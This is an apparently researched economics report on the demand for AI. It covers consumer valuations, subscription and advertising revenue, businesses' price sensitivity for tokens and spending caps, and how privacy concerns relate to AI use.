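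The published median and one other result are enough to roughly reconstruct the March 2026 curve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12 percent of respondents refused $500, so the odds of accepting were 88 to 12, or 7.3. Since $500 is 43.6 times the median of $11.48, b is about 0.53. At $20, the odds of accepting are then (20 / 11.48)^0.53, or 1.34, so 43 percent of users would refuse. The table gives the result for each offer. These figures are reconstructed and are not the shares that the economists observed.

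| Offer for one month without AI | $1 | $10 | $20 | $50 | $100 | $200 | $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who would refuse (reconstruction) | 78% | 52% | 43% | 32% | 24% | 18% | 12% |

The mean of the reconstructed curve is about $100, lower than the published $124.50. A curve of this form with the same median would reach the published mean only if about 18 percent of users refused $500. The economists' fitted curve therefore probably overstates the share of users who refused the highest offer, which would make their mean somewhat too high. The estimate for $20 is more reliable, because the second curve gives a similar figure of 44 percent.

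The reconstructed values are also very unequal. The 24 percent of users who would refuse $100 account for almost 90 percent of the total value, and the lower half of users account for less than 2 percent. The 12 percent who refused $500 contribute $60 of the $100 mean. The total therefore depends mostly on a few hundred people's answers to large offers and on the decision to stop at $500. Some of those people might want far more than $500, for example because they would lose income without AI. The offers were hypothetical, so others might have accepted real money.

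Frequency of use predicted these values best, and income made little difference. After allowing for other differences, the median was about $37 higher for regular users than for infrequent users, but only $2.90 higher for people with a paid subscription than for people without one.

The sum a user asks for to give up AI is what it is worth to her after subtracting its price and drawbacks, so the estimate should rise if products become more reliable or users mind errors less. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded people who had never used AI, so the survey cannot show how many people never tried it because of its price or drawbacks.

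In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the same team later estimated the total at $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user fell slightly after March, so all of the growth came from additional users. If the number of users grew in line with the Real-Time Population Survey, the mean value per user in July would be around $120. A fall this small could easily be due to chance. Light use by newcomers could also lower the average, even if existing users value AI no less than before.

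These totals are far larger than what companies earn from consumers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with about $14 billion of worldwide revenue in 2025. *The consumer surplus from AI* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) gives an earlier estimate for 2024, with a surplus of $97 billion and US revenue of about $7 billion for the main providers. The surplus would still exceed revenue even if hypothetical answers exaggerated it several times over.

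### Why so few users pay

If 56 percent of adults under 65 use AI, and 43 percent of users would refuse $20 to give it up, then about a quarter of adults under 65 appear to value it at more than the price of a standard subscription. That is about eight times the share who pay for it.

Free versions explain much of the difference. Suppose a user would want $40 to go without AI for a month, and a free chatbot already gives her $32 of that value. The subscription is then worth only $8 more to her, so she won't pay $20 for it. The survey offered people money to give up AI entirely, whereas subscribers pay only for what the free version lacks, such as higher usage limits or better models.

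Competition makes this worse for providers. If OpenAI ended its free version, a user could move to Gemini or Claude and lose very little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of different chatbots, or between users of one chatbot and users of several, as one would expect if the products were close substitutes.

About half of users, though, don't think even AI as a whole is worth $20 a month. Providers have begun to offer cheaper plans. Google and OpenAI both introduced ones at around $8 in 2026, according to Parks Associates' *AI is moving beyond free*. In a CivicScience poll cited by Bank of America Institute, 37 percent of people chose none of eight everyday uses of AI as practical or helpful to them, and these people would be unlikely to pay at any price.

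The survey also measured how much money users would accept to give up AI, which is usually more than they would pay for it. If there were no free version, probably well under 43 percent of users would pay $20 for AI.

Some people do not need to pay for AI services because their workplace or university buys them, as many do (New England Public Media, 2026). Sekoul Krastev, a behavioural researcher quoted by New England Public Media, thinks that paying for AI is not yet the norm and that subscriptions will rise sharply once it is, as they did for streaming. Streaming is an imperfect precedent, since viewers could not watch most of a service's films without subscribing. Americans may also be tired of subscriptions, as *A handful of American households pay for AI* (Bisaha, 2026) suggests, but Bank of America Institute's *Consumers subscribe to more spending* (2026) found that spending on subscriptions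 was 7.7 percent higher in July 2026 than a year earlier and had been growing faster than card spending as a whole.

Worries about privacy and errors are a weak explanation for why more people use AI than pay for it. Someone who uses a free chatbot has already accepted that it makes mistakes and receives private information, and a subscription seldom makes either problem worse. Such worries could still discourage subscriptions indirectly, because many of the extra features in paid plans are useful only for longer or more important tasks, and a user who would not trust AI with those tasks has little reason to buy them.

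While free versions remain, price does not stop people from using AI. It mainly limits how much they use it, because free users who reach a usage limit must pay, wait or switch to another provider. The survey suggests that more than half of current users would stop if every provider began charging $20.

### Why surveys find more subscribers

Surveys find many more subscribers than card records do. Parks Associates found that in the second quarter of 2026, 22 percent of consumers in American households with internet access reported using a paid version of a generative AI tool, up from 15 percent in late 2024. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' March survey, 25.5 percent of respondents said they were paying subscribers.

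| Source | Share who pay | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Illingworth, from PNC | About 2% | US households |
| Egan and colleagues | 2.9% | US consumers with an active card |
| Bank of America Institute | About 3% | The bank's households |
| Parks Associates | 22% | Consumers in US internet households |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 25.5% | AI users on an online panel |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed only AI users, which accounts for about half of the difference between the highest figure and Egan and colleagues' 2.9 percent. If 56 percent of adults use AI and a quarter of those users subscribe, about 14 percent of all adults subscribe.

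The survey also asked people to answer yes if their employer paid, and some of Parks Associates' respondents may also have had access through an employer. Those subscriptions do not appear on personal cards. Many subscriptions bought through a phone's app store do not appear either, because the card record may name only Apple or Google. Faisal mentions this as a possible gap in Egan and colleagues' data. If employers paid for half of the 14 percent and app stores billed a third of the rest, card records would show a little under 5 percent of adults paying, which is not far from what they do show.

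The remaining difference could come from who answers online surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues recruited from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money, and they acknowledge that such people may be more comfortable with technology than the average American. Their quotas for age, sex and ethnicity cannot correct for that. The share of adults who pay for AI themselves is therefore probably somewhat above 3 percent and far below 22 percent.

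Surveys also show higher retention than card records do. In a survey by the research firm Recon Analytics (2026), six-month retention was 71 percent for ChatGPT and 74 percent for Claude, compared with 55 and 40 percent in the card records. People who cancelled after a few weeks may have forgotten that they subscribed, or may not think of themselves as former customers.

### Charging with adverts instead

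Providers can also earn money from people who will not subscribe by showing them adverts. Adverts take up users' attention and may make them trust the answers less. Someone who would refuse to pay $20 may still accept adverts if the free version is useful enough to outweigh the annoyance.

ChatGPT has shown adverts since early 2026. The company SE Ranking entered 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and saw adverts on 25 to 30 percent of commercial queries, about as often as in Google's AI Mode (Kitson, 2026, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*). By September, adverts appeared in 47 percent of American desktop users' conversations about video games (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*). Adverts appear on the low-cost plan as well as the free one (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026, *Understanding the beginning of advertising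 on ChatGPT*), so some users now see adverts even though they pay for a subscription.

It is uncertain whether adverts can cover the cost of serving free users. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) calculates that a click on a ChatGPT advert is worth about $0.26 to an advertiser who wants the same return as on Google, although one known account paid $1.72 per click. To bring in as much as a $20 monthly subscription, a free user would have to click on about 12 adverts a month at $1.72 each, or 77 at $0.26. Adverts do not need to raise that much from light users, who cost much less than $20 a month to serve, but advertisers are unlikely to keep paying over six times what a click is worth to them.

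There is no good evidence that adverts in ChatGPT have driven users away. Overall use of AI in the United States rose by about 4 percentage points between February and May 2026, after the adverts began. But that figure covers every chatbot, so it could have risen even if people were leaving ChatGPT for rivals without adverts. Use might also have grown faster without the adverts.

The closest we have to direct evidence is what free users told Recon Analytics about paying. Among casual users, the share who said they would never pay rose from 28.8 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 36.8 percent a year later. Among heavy users, it stayed between 13 and 18 percent after the adverts began. Recon Analytics regards the rise among casual users as a warning about the advertising strategy, but the adverts may not have caused it. Casual users who were willing to pay may have subscribed in the meantime,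 and newer users may be less interested in AI. People who say they will never pay may also be content to keep using a free product with adverts.

ChatGPT users can now switch off adverts without paying, but they get less from the free version if they do, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT will let you ditch ads for free*. The number who do this may be a better test of how much people mind the adverts, provided that they know the option exists.

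## Do businesses buy more AI when it gets cheaper?

Most people who use AI at home pay nothing for it, but businesses often pay for each request, so their response to price is easier to observe. In the short run, that response seems modest. The highest of three estimates implies that when a seller halves its price, use of its service slightly more than doubles, so spending barely changes. But over several years, use has grown far more than a response of that size could explain. Better models and new ways of using them probably account for much of the difference. By 2026, the bills were large enough that many firms had set limits.

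### How firms pay for AI

A firm that builds AI into its own software usually reaches a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The seller charges by the token, a fragment of text such as a short word or part of a longer one. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of token. Prompt tokens are the text the firm sends, completion tokens are the text the model returns, and reasoning tokens are the text some models produce to work through a problem before they answer. Cached tokens are text the firm has sent before, which the seller can process again at a discount.

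Buyers in 2025 paid, on average, about $1 per million prompt tokens and $3 per million completion tokens. At those prices, sending a 10,000-token document and getting a 1,000-token answer costs 1.3 cents. An AI agent costs much more because it calls the model repeatedly and resends much of its earlier work each time. An agent that makes 200 calls, each with 50,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 completion tokens, costs $10.60 before any discount for cached text.

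According to *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026), the main developers charge the same list price for every token sold this way, with no subscription fees or volume discounts. Large firms can negotiate their own contracts. Many coding assistants and other tools for employees have instead been sold for a flat monthly fee, so an extra request cost the firm nothing until it reached a usage limit.

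### Cheaper capability and steady prices

Demirer and colleagues collected data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models, and from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. They found that the price of using a model that matched GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on standard tests fell about a thousandfold in two years. But the average price OpenRouter's customers paid per token stayed roughly steady through 2025, because they kept switching to better models, which often cost about as much as the ones they replaced.

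Few buyers can have seen prices fall by close to a thousandfold, because that figure tracks the cheapest model at a fixed level of capability. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) gives more weight to the models people used most. It estimates that the price of a given level of capability fell by 71 percent a year between February 2024 and October 2026, or about twelvefold every two years. The decline came from new models, because sellers rarely cut the price of existing ones. The average price paid fell by only 17 percent a year.

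Buyers could have saved more by choosing open models, which anyone can download and any company with the right hardware can host. Demirer and colleagues found that these cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same test scores. Yet open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens was only about 25 percent in January 2025. It rose to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, put the share at about a third in late 2025.

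One possible reason is that test scores miss differences in quality. Demirer and colleagues also suggest that buyers may worry about privacy or want better customer support. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) adds that a model with cheaper tokens may need more attempts and more human review. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but a model with cheaper tokens can easily cost more per task. Suppose a cheap model costs 10 cents an attempt and needs three attempts and five minutes of checking, while an expensive one costs $1, succeeds the first time and needs two minutes. If the employee's time costs $60 an hour, the task costs $5.30 with the cheap model and $3 with the expensive one. A firm that finds mistakes costly may therefore care less about the price of tokens.

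Firms may not always buy the best model for serious work. In late 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $1.40 per million prompt tokens for search engine optimization but 16 cents for legal work. Law firms with their own contracts would not appear in these data, so the legal figure may mostly reflect simple, high-volume processing.

Open models have probably gained ground since then. The Financial Times' *‘We created a monster’* (June 2026) reported that Chinese models, many of them open, had overtaken American ones in tokens used on OpenRouter that year.

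### How buyers respond to a price cut

Comparing the use of cheap and expensive models is a poor way to measure price sensitivity, because the expensive ones are usually better and a weak model may attract few users however cheap it is. Aubakirova and colleagues made this comparison and found that a 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. They call demand relatively inelastic, meaning it responds little to price, but do not claim to have isolated the effect of price.

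Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same open model. If one company cuts its price and use of its copy rises relative to use of another company's identical copy, the quality of the model cannot be the reason. They used 32,539 daily observations and allowed for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity. They estimated an elasticity of 1.11, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

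If the elasticity is the same at every price, halving the price multiplies the quantity bought by 2 to the power of the elasticity, and multiplies spending by half that factor. With an elasticity of 1.1, businesses would buy 2.14 times as much and spend 7% more. Spending would fall by about a fifth at the low end of the confidence interval and rise by about two-fifths at the high end.

In a third estimate, Zhang and colleagues compared models on OpenRouter, allowing for capability, speed and other features, and found an elasticity of about 0.7. The true figure may be higher, because expensive models may have advantages that the data do not capture.

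| Source | Comparison | Elasticity | Quantity if the price halves | Spending if the price halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models, ignoring quality | 0.05–0.07 | × 1.04 | × 0.52 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Different models, allowing for quality | About 0.7 | × 1.6 | × 0.8 |
| Demirer and colleagues | The same model from different hosts | 1.1 | × 2.14 | × 1.07 |

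None of these figures measures how total demand for AI responds to price. Suppose two hosts each serve 100 million tokens a day, and one of them halves its price. Its use rises to 214 million, but 90 million of the extra 114 million tokens come from the other host, and only 24 million are new. If both hosts halved their prices, customers would have no new reason to switch, and total use might rise by only about 24 percent. Total spending would then fall by 38 percent. OpenRouter also makes demand appear more sensitive to price, because customers can let its software choose a host partly by price.

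For these reasons, Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity of total demand is substantially smaller than their estimate. They see this as evidence against a short-run Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use leads people to consume more of it overall.

For companies selling identical models, 1.1 is also surprisingly low. If buyers cared only about price, a host that charged more than its rivals would lose nearly all its customers. But hosts differ in speed, reliability and how they treat customers' data, and some buyers may not think the savings are worth the trouble of switching.

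Demand could respond more strongly to lower prices over several years, because firms need time to decide where to use AI, and daily price changes show little about those decisions. Even on OpenRouter, where a developer can change models by editing one line of code, Zhang and colleagues estimate that buyers take five and a half weeks to make half of their eventual adjustment to a change in the market. Many products that would make cheap AI useful also do not exist yet. In a 2026 version of the first paper, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis describe such applications as still in their infancy in most industries, in a passage quoted by asator in *KI ist anders*. They called their original elasticity estimate preliminary, and the abstract of the journal version does not mention one.

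### Why use has grown so much faster

OpenRouter's customers used 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. Weekly use grew almost 14,000-fold, doubling about every ten weeks.

Lower prices can explain only part of this growth in use. The price of a given capability fell 71 percent a year, or about 27-fold over the period. With an elasticity of 1.1, that would have increased use about 38-fold, leaving a further 360-fold increase unexplained. The elasticity would have to be about 2.9 for lower prices to explain all the growth. Even this calculation overstates the role of price, because it treats improvements in the models as price cuts.

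Some of the remaining growth may have come from developers who began buying through OpenRouter instead of elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues found that the platform's token volume grew no faster than the token count Google reports across its products, which suggests that the growth was not unique to OpenRouter. But sales on the platform grew at least tenfold a year, compared with about threefold at OpenAI and four- to fivefold at Anthropic, so spending on OpenRouter is a poor measure of how fast business spending has grown overall.

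A model's capability strongly affects which product people buy. Zhang and colleagues estimate that improving capability by one standard deviation, a measure of how much models typically differ, multiplies a model's share of use by about 15. By their estimates, a seller would have to cut its price by about 98 percent for the same gain, though a smaller cut would be enough if these estimates understate how much buyers respond to price.

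A model can gain share without increasing total AI use. Demirer and colleagues found that after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released the same month, seemed to add to total use. Aubakirova and colleagues likewise think that very cheap models led developers to use AI for many more tasks. This evidence supports the idea that low prices create new demand, but there was no comparison group, and total use was already growing quickly.

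Agents are another likely cause. They can use thousands of times as many tokens as a single question, so a firm's token use can rise sharply without more people using AI. The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’* reported in June 2026 that agents had tripled businesses' AI bills even as token prices fell.

### Heavy users

Staff at AI companies show how much people may use AI when someone else pays. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

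The investor Tunguz, reading from an earlier OpenAI chart, put the median at $14 a day in late March 2026 and more than $600 a day by mid-August. Token prices did not fall nearly fast enough to explain that increase. By August, the typical researcher was running four agents at once.

These researchers also accepted frequent failures. Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents completed only 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That may be tolerable when an expert can quickly spot a failed attempt and run another.

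The $2,400 does not measure willingness to pay, because the researchers do not pay for what they use. OpenAI's cost of running its own models is also probably below the list price, although it gives up computing capacity that it could have sold to customers. How businesses respond when they are billed for their use is a better test of how much cost they will tolerate.

### Budgets and caps

In early 2026, some large companies encouraged employees to use as many tokens as possible, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Uber then spent its entire AI budget for the year by April. It now limits each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Walmart capped the use of its internal coding agent, and Amazon told employees not to use AI just for the sake of it.

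Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) spoke to more than 50 companies for *TokenBudgeting* and found that most capped spending on AI. An aerospace manufacturer allowed $250 a month per employee and a pharmaceutical company $500, while budgets at Workday and Stripe were about $2,000. At many of the companies, most employees used far less than the limit. The three work for SemiAnalysis, which sells research to investors, and they argue that reports of cutbacks are exaggerated.

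They also cite data from Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses. The table lists these figures with other caps and spending, converted to yearly amounts where necessary. Willison calculated Uber's figure for an engineer who uses two tools, and it equals about 11 percent of the median pay of Uber's American software engineers. Apple's figure comes from *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026), which reported that the company cut some engineers' allowance from $300 to $200 a day in October.

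| Company or group | Cap or actual spending | Dollars per employee per year |
|---|---|---|
| Median Ramp customer | Spending | 136 |
| Aerospace manufacturer | Cap | 3,000 |
| Ramp customer at the 90th percentile | Spending | About 7,300 |
| Workday and Stripe | Budget | About 24,000 |
| Uber, two coding tools | Cap | 36,000 |
| Apple, some engineers | Cap | About 50,000 |
| Ramp customer at the 99th percentile | Spending | Almost 90,000 |
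| OpenAI, median researcher | Use at list prices | About 600,000 |

The caps show that businesses' tolerance for cost has limits, but some of the use they cut was waste. Employees at Amazon and Meta had competed for places on leaderboards of AI use, and some at Meta ran agents for hours just to use up tokens. A company that stops this may lose nothing of value. In other cases, managers could not tell what they were getting for the money. Uber's president said it was hard to connect the company's use of AI with more useful features for customers, and ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026) reported that costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity.

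Changes in billing also made costs more visible. When Anthropic moved the software company Workato from a flat fee to token billing in May, Workato's spending rose sevenfold on the first day, the Financial Times reported. Workato left access unrestricted but encouraged employees to use older, cheaper models by default. One travel company also made a cheaper version of Claude the default for its staff while keeping the best version available, and AT&T cut the cost of some advanced tasks by up to 56 percent by sending requests to cheaper models, according to Blake. Firms that switch to cheaper models can spend less without using AI less.

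Total business spending on AI was still growing in June, according to the Financial Times. Sellers were also short of capacity. Orosz (2026) reported that GitHub Copilot and Anthropic had begun limiting less profitable individual users to serve businesses, some of which had increased their spending tenfold within months. If sellers can't meet demand, growth in use would understate how much firms would buy at current prices.

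Price therefore mainly constrains firms that already use AI heavily. At the median company in Ramp's data, halving the price would save $68 per employee a year if use stayed the same. A saving that small is unlikely to persuade such a firm to use AI for more of its work.

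## Do privacy worries stop people using AI?

Most people who use AI worry about their privacy, but this seems to stop few people from using it. Four in five American users say they are concerned about how companies use their conversations, and about 60 percent don't know whether their assistant's maker trains on what they type. In Europe, only 7 percent of people who don't use generative AI give privacy or security as their reason. Worry more clearly affects what users do with AI, such as whether they ask it for personal advice or let it read their email.

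### The privacy paradox

People often give away data they say they want to protect, a pattern researchers call the privacy paradox. In one well-known example, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered thousands of its students a choice of digital wallets. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2017) found that a small reward made students much more likely to share their friends' contact details. The random order in which the wallets appeared on the screen also influenced which one students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences.

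Sharing a friend's details mostly puts the friend at risk, so that result is weak evidence of how much the students valued their own privacy. But people also give up their own data for small savings. *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) describes a German experiment that let people buy a DVD from either of two shops. One charged a euro less but asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked for year of birth and favourite colour. Nearly everyone chose the cheaper shop, although 75 percent had reported a very strong interest in data protection. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) notes that when the prices were equal, buyers showed no preference for the shop that asked for less.

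Solove disputes some commentators' conclusion that people do not value privacy much. He argues that a choice about one piece of data in one shop is different from a general attitude to privacy, so it cannot show that the attitude is insincere. He adds that resignation is reasonable because nobody can keep track of what thousands of organisations will do with their data over many years. Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein, in *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information*, emphasise that people are unsure what the consequences of sharing data will be, and even how much they would mind them. Their concern also varies with the setting, and companies can influence it.

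How privacy risks affect AI use depends on which explanation is right. If people are indifferent, even a serious leak should not reduce use. If they are badly informed, clear facts about a product's risks could change their behaviour. If they are resigned, they may keep using the product even after learning the facts and disliking them.

Cofone tried to find out whether people give up privacy because they lack information or because they give in to temptation. He offered 357 Americans a $7 Starbucks voucher if a website could publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if it couldn't. They could choose immediately or wait a week for more details about the website. People who are unsure about the risk should be willing to pay to wait, while those who expect to give in to temptation should be willing to pay to choose privacy early. Charging a dollar to wait cut the share who waited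 from 22 to 14 percent, and charging a dollar to choose early cut the share who immediately chose privacy from 25 to 10 percent.

Cofone concludes that uncertainty matters more than temptation, because the charge put off fewer of the people who wanted to wait. But each group had only about 120 people, so the difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance. When choosing early cost a dollar, 29 percent of people still immediately took the voucher that required disclosure, even though waiting would have got them a better one. They may just have wanted to finish the survey, and similar impatience probably affects how people deal with privacy settings.

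### What users say they would pay for privacy

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) gives the most detailed estimates of what privacy is worth to AI users. In June 2026, Zou surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month, and weighted their answers to match the population of AI users. Each person made six choices between two imaginary plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied at random in monthly price and in whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the provider trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

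Zou analyzed the choices with a logit model, which gives each plan a score. One can write the score as

U = −(r × review) − (t × training) − (s × sponsored answers) − (k × price)

The price is in dollars, and each of the other features counts as 1 if the plan has it and 0 if not. The probability that someone chooses plan 1 over plan 2 is then

exp(U₁) / (exp(U₁) + exp(U₂))

The values of r, t, s and k are those that best fit people's choices. Human review lowers a plan's score by r, the same amount as a price rise of r/k dollars. Zou therefore takes r/k as the amount people would pay each month to avoid human review, and she estimates the value of the other features the same way.

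| Feature to avoid | Value per month | Non-sensitive tasks | Highly sensitive tasks | Effect on the chance of choosing a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 | 11.6 points |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | Little change | Little change | 6.7 points |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 | 3.1 points |

The most concerned users were willing to pay more than $15 a month to avoid human review and almost $7 to avoid training. Users apparently mind a person reading their words much more than a company using them to improve a model, although training gets more attention in public debate. As Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chat First, Worry Later*, OpenAI can already review what people type for breaches of its rules. Many users therefore accept what they would pay most to avoid, though some of them probably don't know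 about it.

The dollar values make people's preference for privacy look stronger than their choices do. Each extra dollar on the price made people about one percentage point less likely to choose a plan, which implies that k is about 0.04 and r about 0.45. If two plans differed only in whether humans could review conversations, about 61 percent of people would choose the one without review. If that plan cost $8 more, its share would fall to about 53 percent.

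People also responded much less to these imaginary prices than they do to real ones. If both plans cost $20 and one provider raised its price by 10 percent, the survey responses imply that its share would fall from 50 to 48 percent, a loss of about 4 percent of its customers. The model that Egan and colleagues built from card payments implies a loss of 46 percent. The comparison is rough, because real customers can also switch to a free version. But if real buyers are ten times as sensitive to price and no more sensitive to privacy, avoiding human review is worth about $1 a month, not $11. As in other hypothetical surveys, the ranking of the features is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

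Earlier research on email also suggests that users put a lower dollar value on privacy than Zou's survey found. Solove reports a study by Strahilevitz and Kugler in which Gmail users rated the automated scanning of their messages 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35 percent would pay anything for a service without it. The median amount among those willing to pay was $15 a year, whereas the average user in Zou's survey valued avoiding training at about $36 a year. Strahilevitz and Kugler also found no evidence that dislike of scanning was driving people to other email services.

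More than 80 percent of the people Zou surveyed were concerned about the use of their data, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. That figure is probably too high for American users overall, since card records suggest that far fewer pay for AI at all. Zou attributes the gap between concern and action to ignorance. She counted how many of five protective tools people had used, such as temporary chats and deleting their history. Those who knew whether their assistant trained on conversations had used 0.34 more tools than those who did not, after allowing for other differences. Each extra point of concern, on a scale from one to five, was associated with using only 0.17 more tools.

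But the least and most concerned people are four points apart, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.67 tools, twice the effect of knowing the policy. People who already want to protect their data may also be the ones who look up the policy, so knowing it may not be what makes them act. Athey and colleagues found that giving people more information about privacy trade-offs did not stop them from acting against their stated preferences, so better information might change less than Zou expects.

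Zou works for a company, Profound, rather than a university. Like Brynjolfsson and colleagues, she recruited her respondents through Prolific, so they may not be typical users. Her survey is also poorly suited to measuring whether privacy worries stop people using AI, because it covers only people who already use it and her model leaves out the cases in which they rejected both plans. Her estimates show how privacy affects the choice between AI products, but not how many people would go without AI.

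### When users do not know the risk

Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, tested whether people would share personal data to use an AI system when real money was at stake. They offered 610 Americans and other English speakers a choice between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and, if they shared their data, a basket worth 35 coins chosen by a personalised AI system. Fifty coins were worth a dollar. If the data leaked, a pricing algorithm would charge them 30 coins more for a later purchase.

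Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was exactly 30 percent, while others knew only that it was between 10 and 50 percent. At 30 percent, the expected loss is 9 coins, so the AI basket is worth 26 coins on average, more than the standard one. Even at 50 percent, the two baskets are worth the same on average, so a person who cared only about money and did not mind the gamble would have no reason to refuse the AI system.

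Erlei and colleagues also used a comparison group to distinguish a dislike of leaks from a dislike of risk in general. This group shared the same data and faced the same possible loss, but from a random surcharge instead of a leak.

| What could trigger the loss | 30% risk: share using the AI system | 10–50% risk: share using the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| A random surcharge | About 50% | 56% |
| A leak of answers about preferences, such as attitudes to risk | About 50% | 42% |
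| A leak of gender, age and income range | About 50% | 34% |

When people knew the risk, a possible leak deterred them no more than a surcharge did, but with about 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of ten percentage points. When the risk was uncertain, a possible leak of personal details reduced use by 22 points, or about two-fifths. A possible leak of preferences reduced it by 14 points, which was barely statistically significant.

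One possible explanation is that people given a range assume the highest risk in it. Someone who expects a 50 percent chance of a leak gains nothing on average from the AI system, so even slight discomfort about privacy is enough to make them refuse. That would explain why the same discomfort made no visible difference at 30 percent, when refusing meant giving up six coins.

The uncertain version is closer to real life, since AI companies do not publish the probability that they will leak a conversation. Yet Cofone thinks uncertainty makes people share more, because they give little weight to a harm they cannot picture. Both could be right, because Erlei and colleagues' participants had to read about the leak and answer questions on it correctly before they chose, while a person opening a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet may not think about leaks at all. If so, the 22-point effect is a better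 guide to how people would respond to a prominent but vague warning in an app than to how they behave now.

The participants could also bid for a label guaranteeing no leak in a second round. A computer drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. This removes any reason to bid less than the label is worth. The label was worth at most 15 coins, the extra value of the AI basket. People who had used the AI system bid 17.7 coins on average (about 35 cents), and those who had refused it bid 13.6 (about 27 cents).

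Erlei and colleagues see these bids as strong demand for proof that a product is safe. But people bid about as much to avoid the surcharge as to avoid a leak, so most of the demand was probably for protection from losing money, not for privacy. Bids could range from 0 to 30, and people who are unsure often bid near the middle. Participants also knew the label was perfectly reliable, so a real one would be less convincing.

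### Use after bans and leaks

In the spring of 2023, ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Italian programmers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting around the block.

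People who evaded the ban evidently did not share the regulator's worries, or thought ChatGPT was worth the risk. But programmers are not typical users, and their code often contains little personal information. The recovery in output might also mean that many of them managed without ChatGPT. Output had fallen by half, which seems too much to result only from losing a four-month-old product, so programmers probably also lost some time looking for alternatives.

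Leaks are a better test because people remain free to stay or leave. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes two. In December 2024, the chatbot provider WotNot was found to have exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs. In August 2025, researchers discovered that some ChatGPT conversations, including ones containing passport numbers and medical records, were searchable on Google because users had shared them without realising how public they would become.

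Neither leak caused a visible fall in AI use in the United States. In the Real-Time Population Survey, the share of adults under 65 using generative AI rose by between one and two points in the three months around each leak. Changes that small could be due to chance, so the leaks could still have had a small effect. People who switched chatbots would also still count as users, and many users may never have heard about the leaks. Those who did may have become more worried but kept using AI. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 2.5 million Reddit posts about ChatGPT that found users grew more concerned about privacy after security incidents.

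In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, the odds of using the AI system in the second round were about six times as high for people whose data had leaked in the first round as for others. The researchers suggest that people may get used to leaks or become resigned to them. A simpler explanation is that only people who chose the AI system in the first round could suffer a leak, and people who liked it once were likely to choose it again. Even so, the leak did not drive most of them away. They did raise their bids for the privacy label by about three coins afterward, so they cared enough about the leak to pay slightly more for protection.

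### Why non-users stay away

Surveys of non-users are the most direct evidence of whether privacy concerns limit how many people use AI. According to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals*, 64 percent of Europeans who had not used generative AI in 2025 said they did not need it. Another 14 percent were not sure how to use it, 9 percent had not heard of it, and 7 percent had privacy and security concerns. EIGE's *Individuals* shows that this last answer option also mentioned safety, so the share concerned about privacy alone would be smaller.

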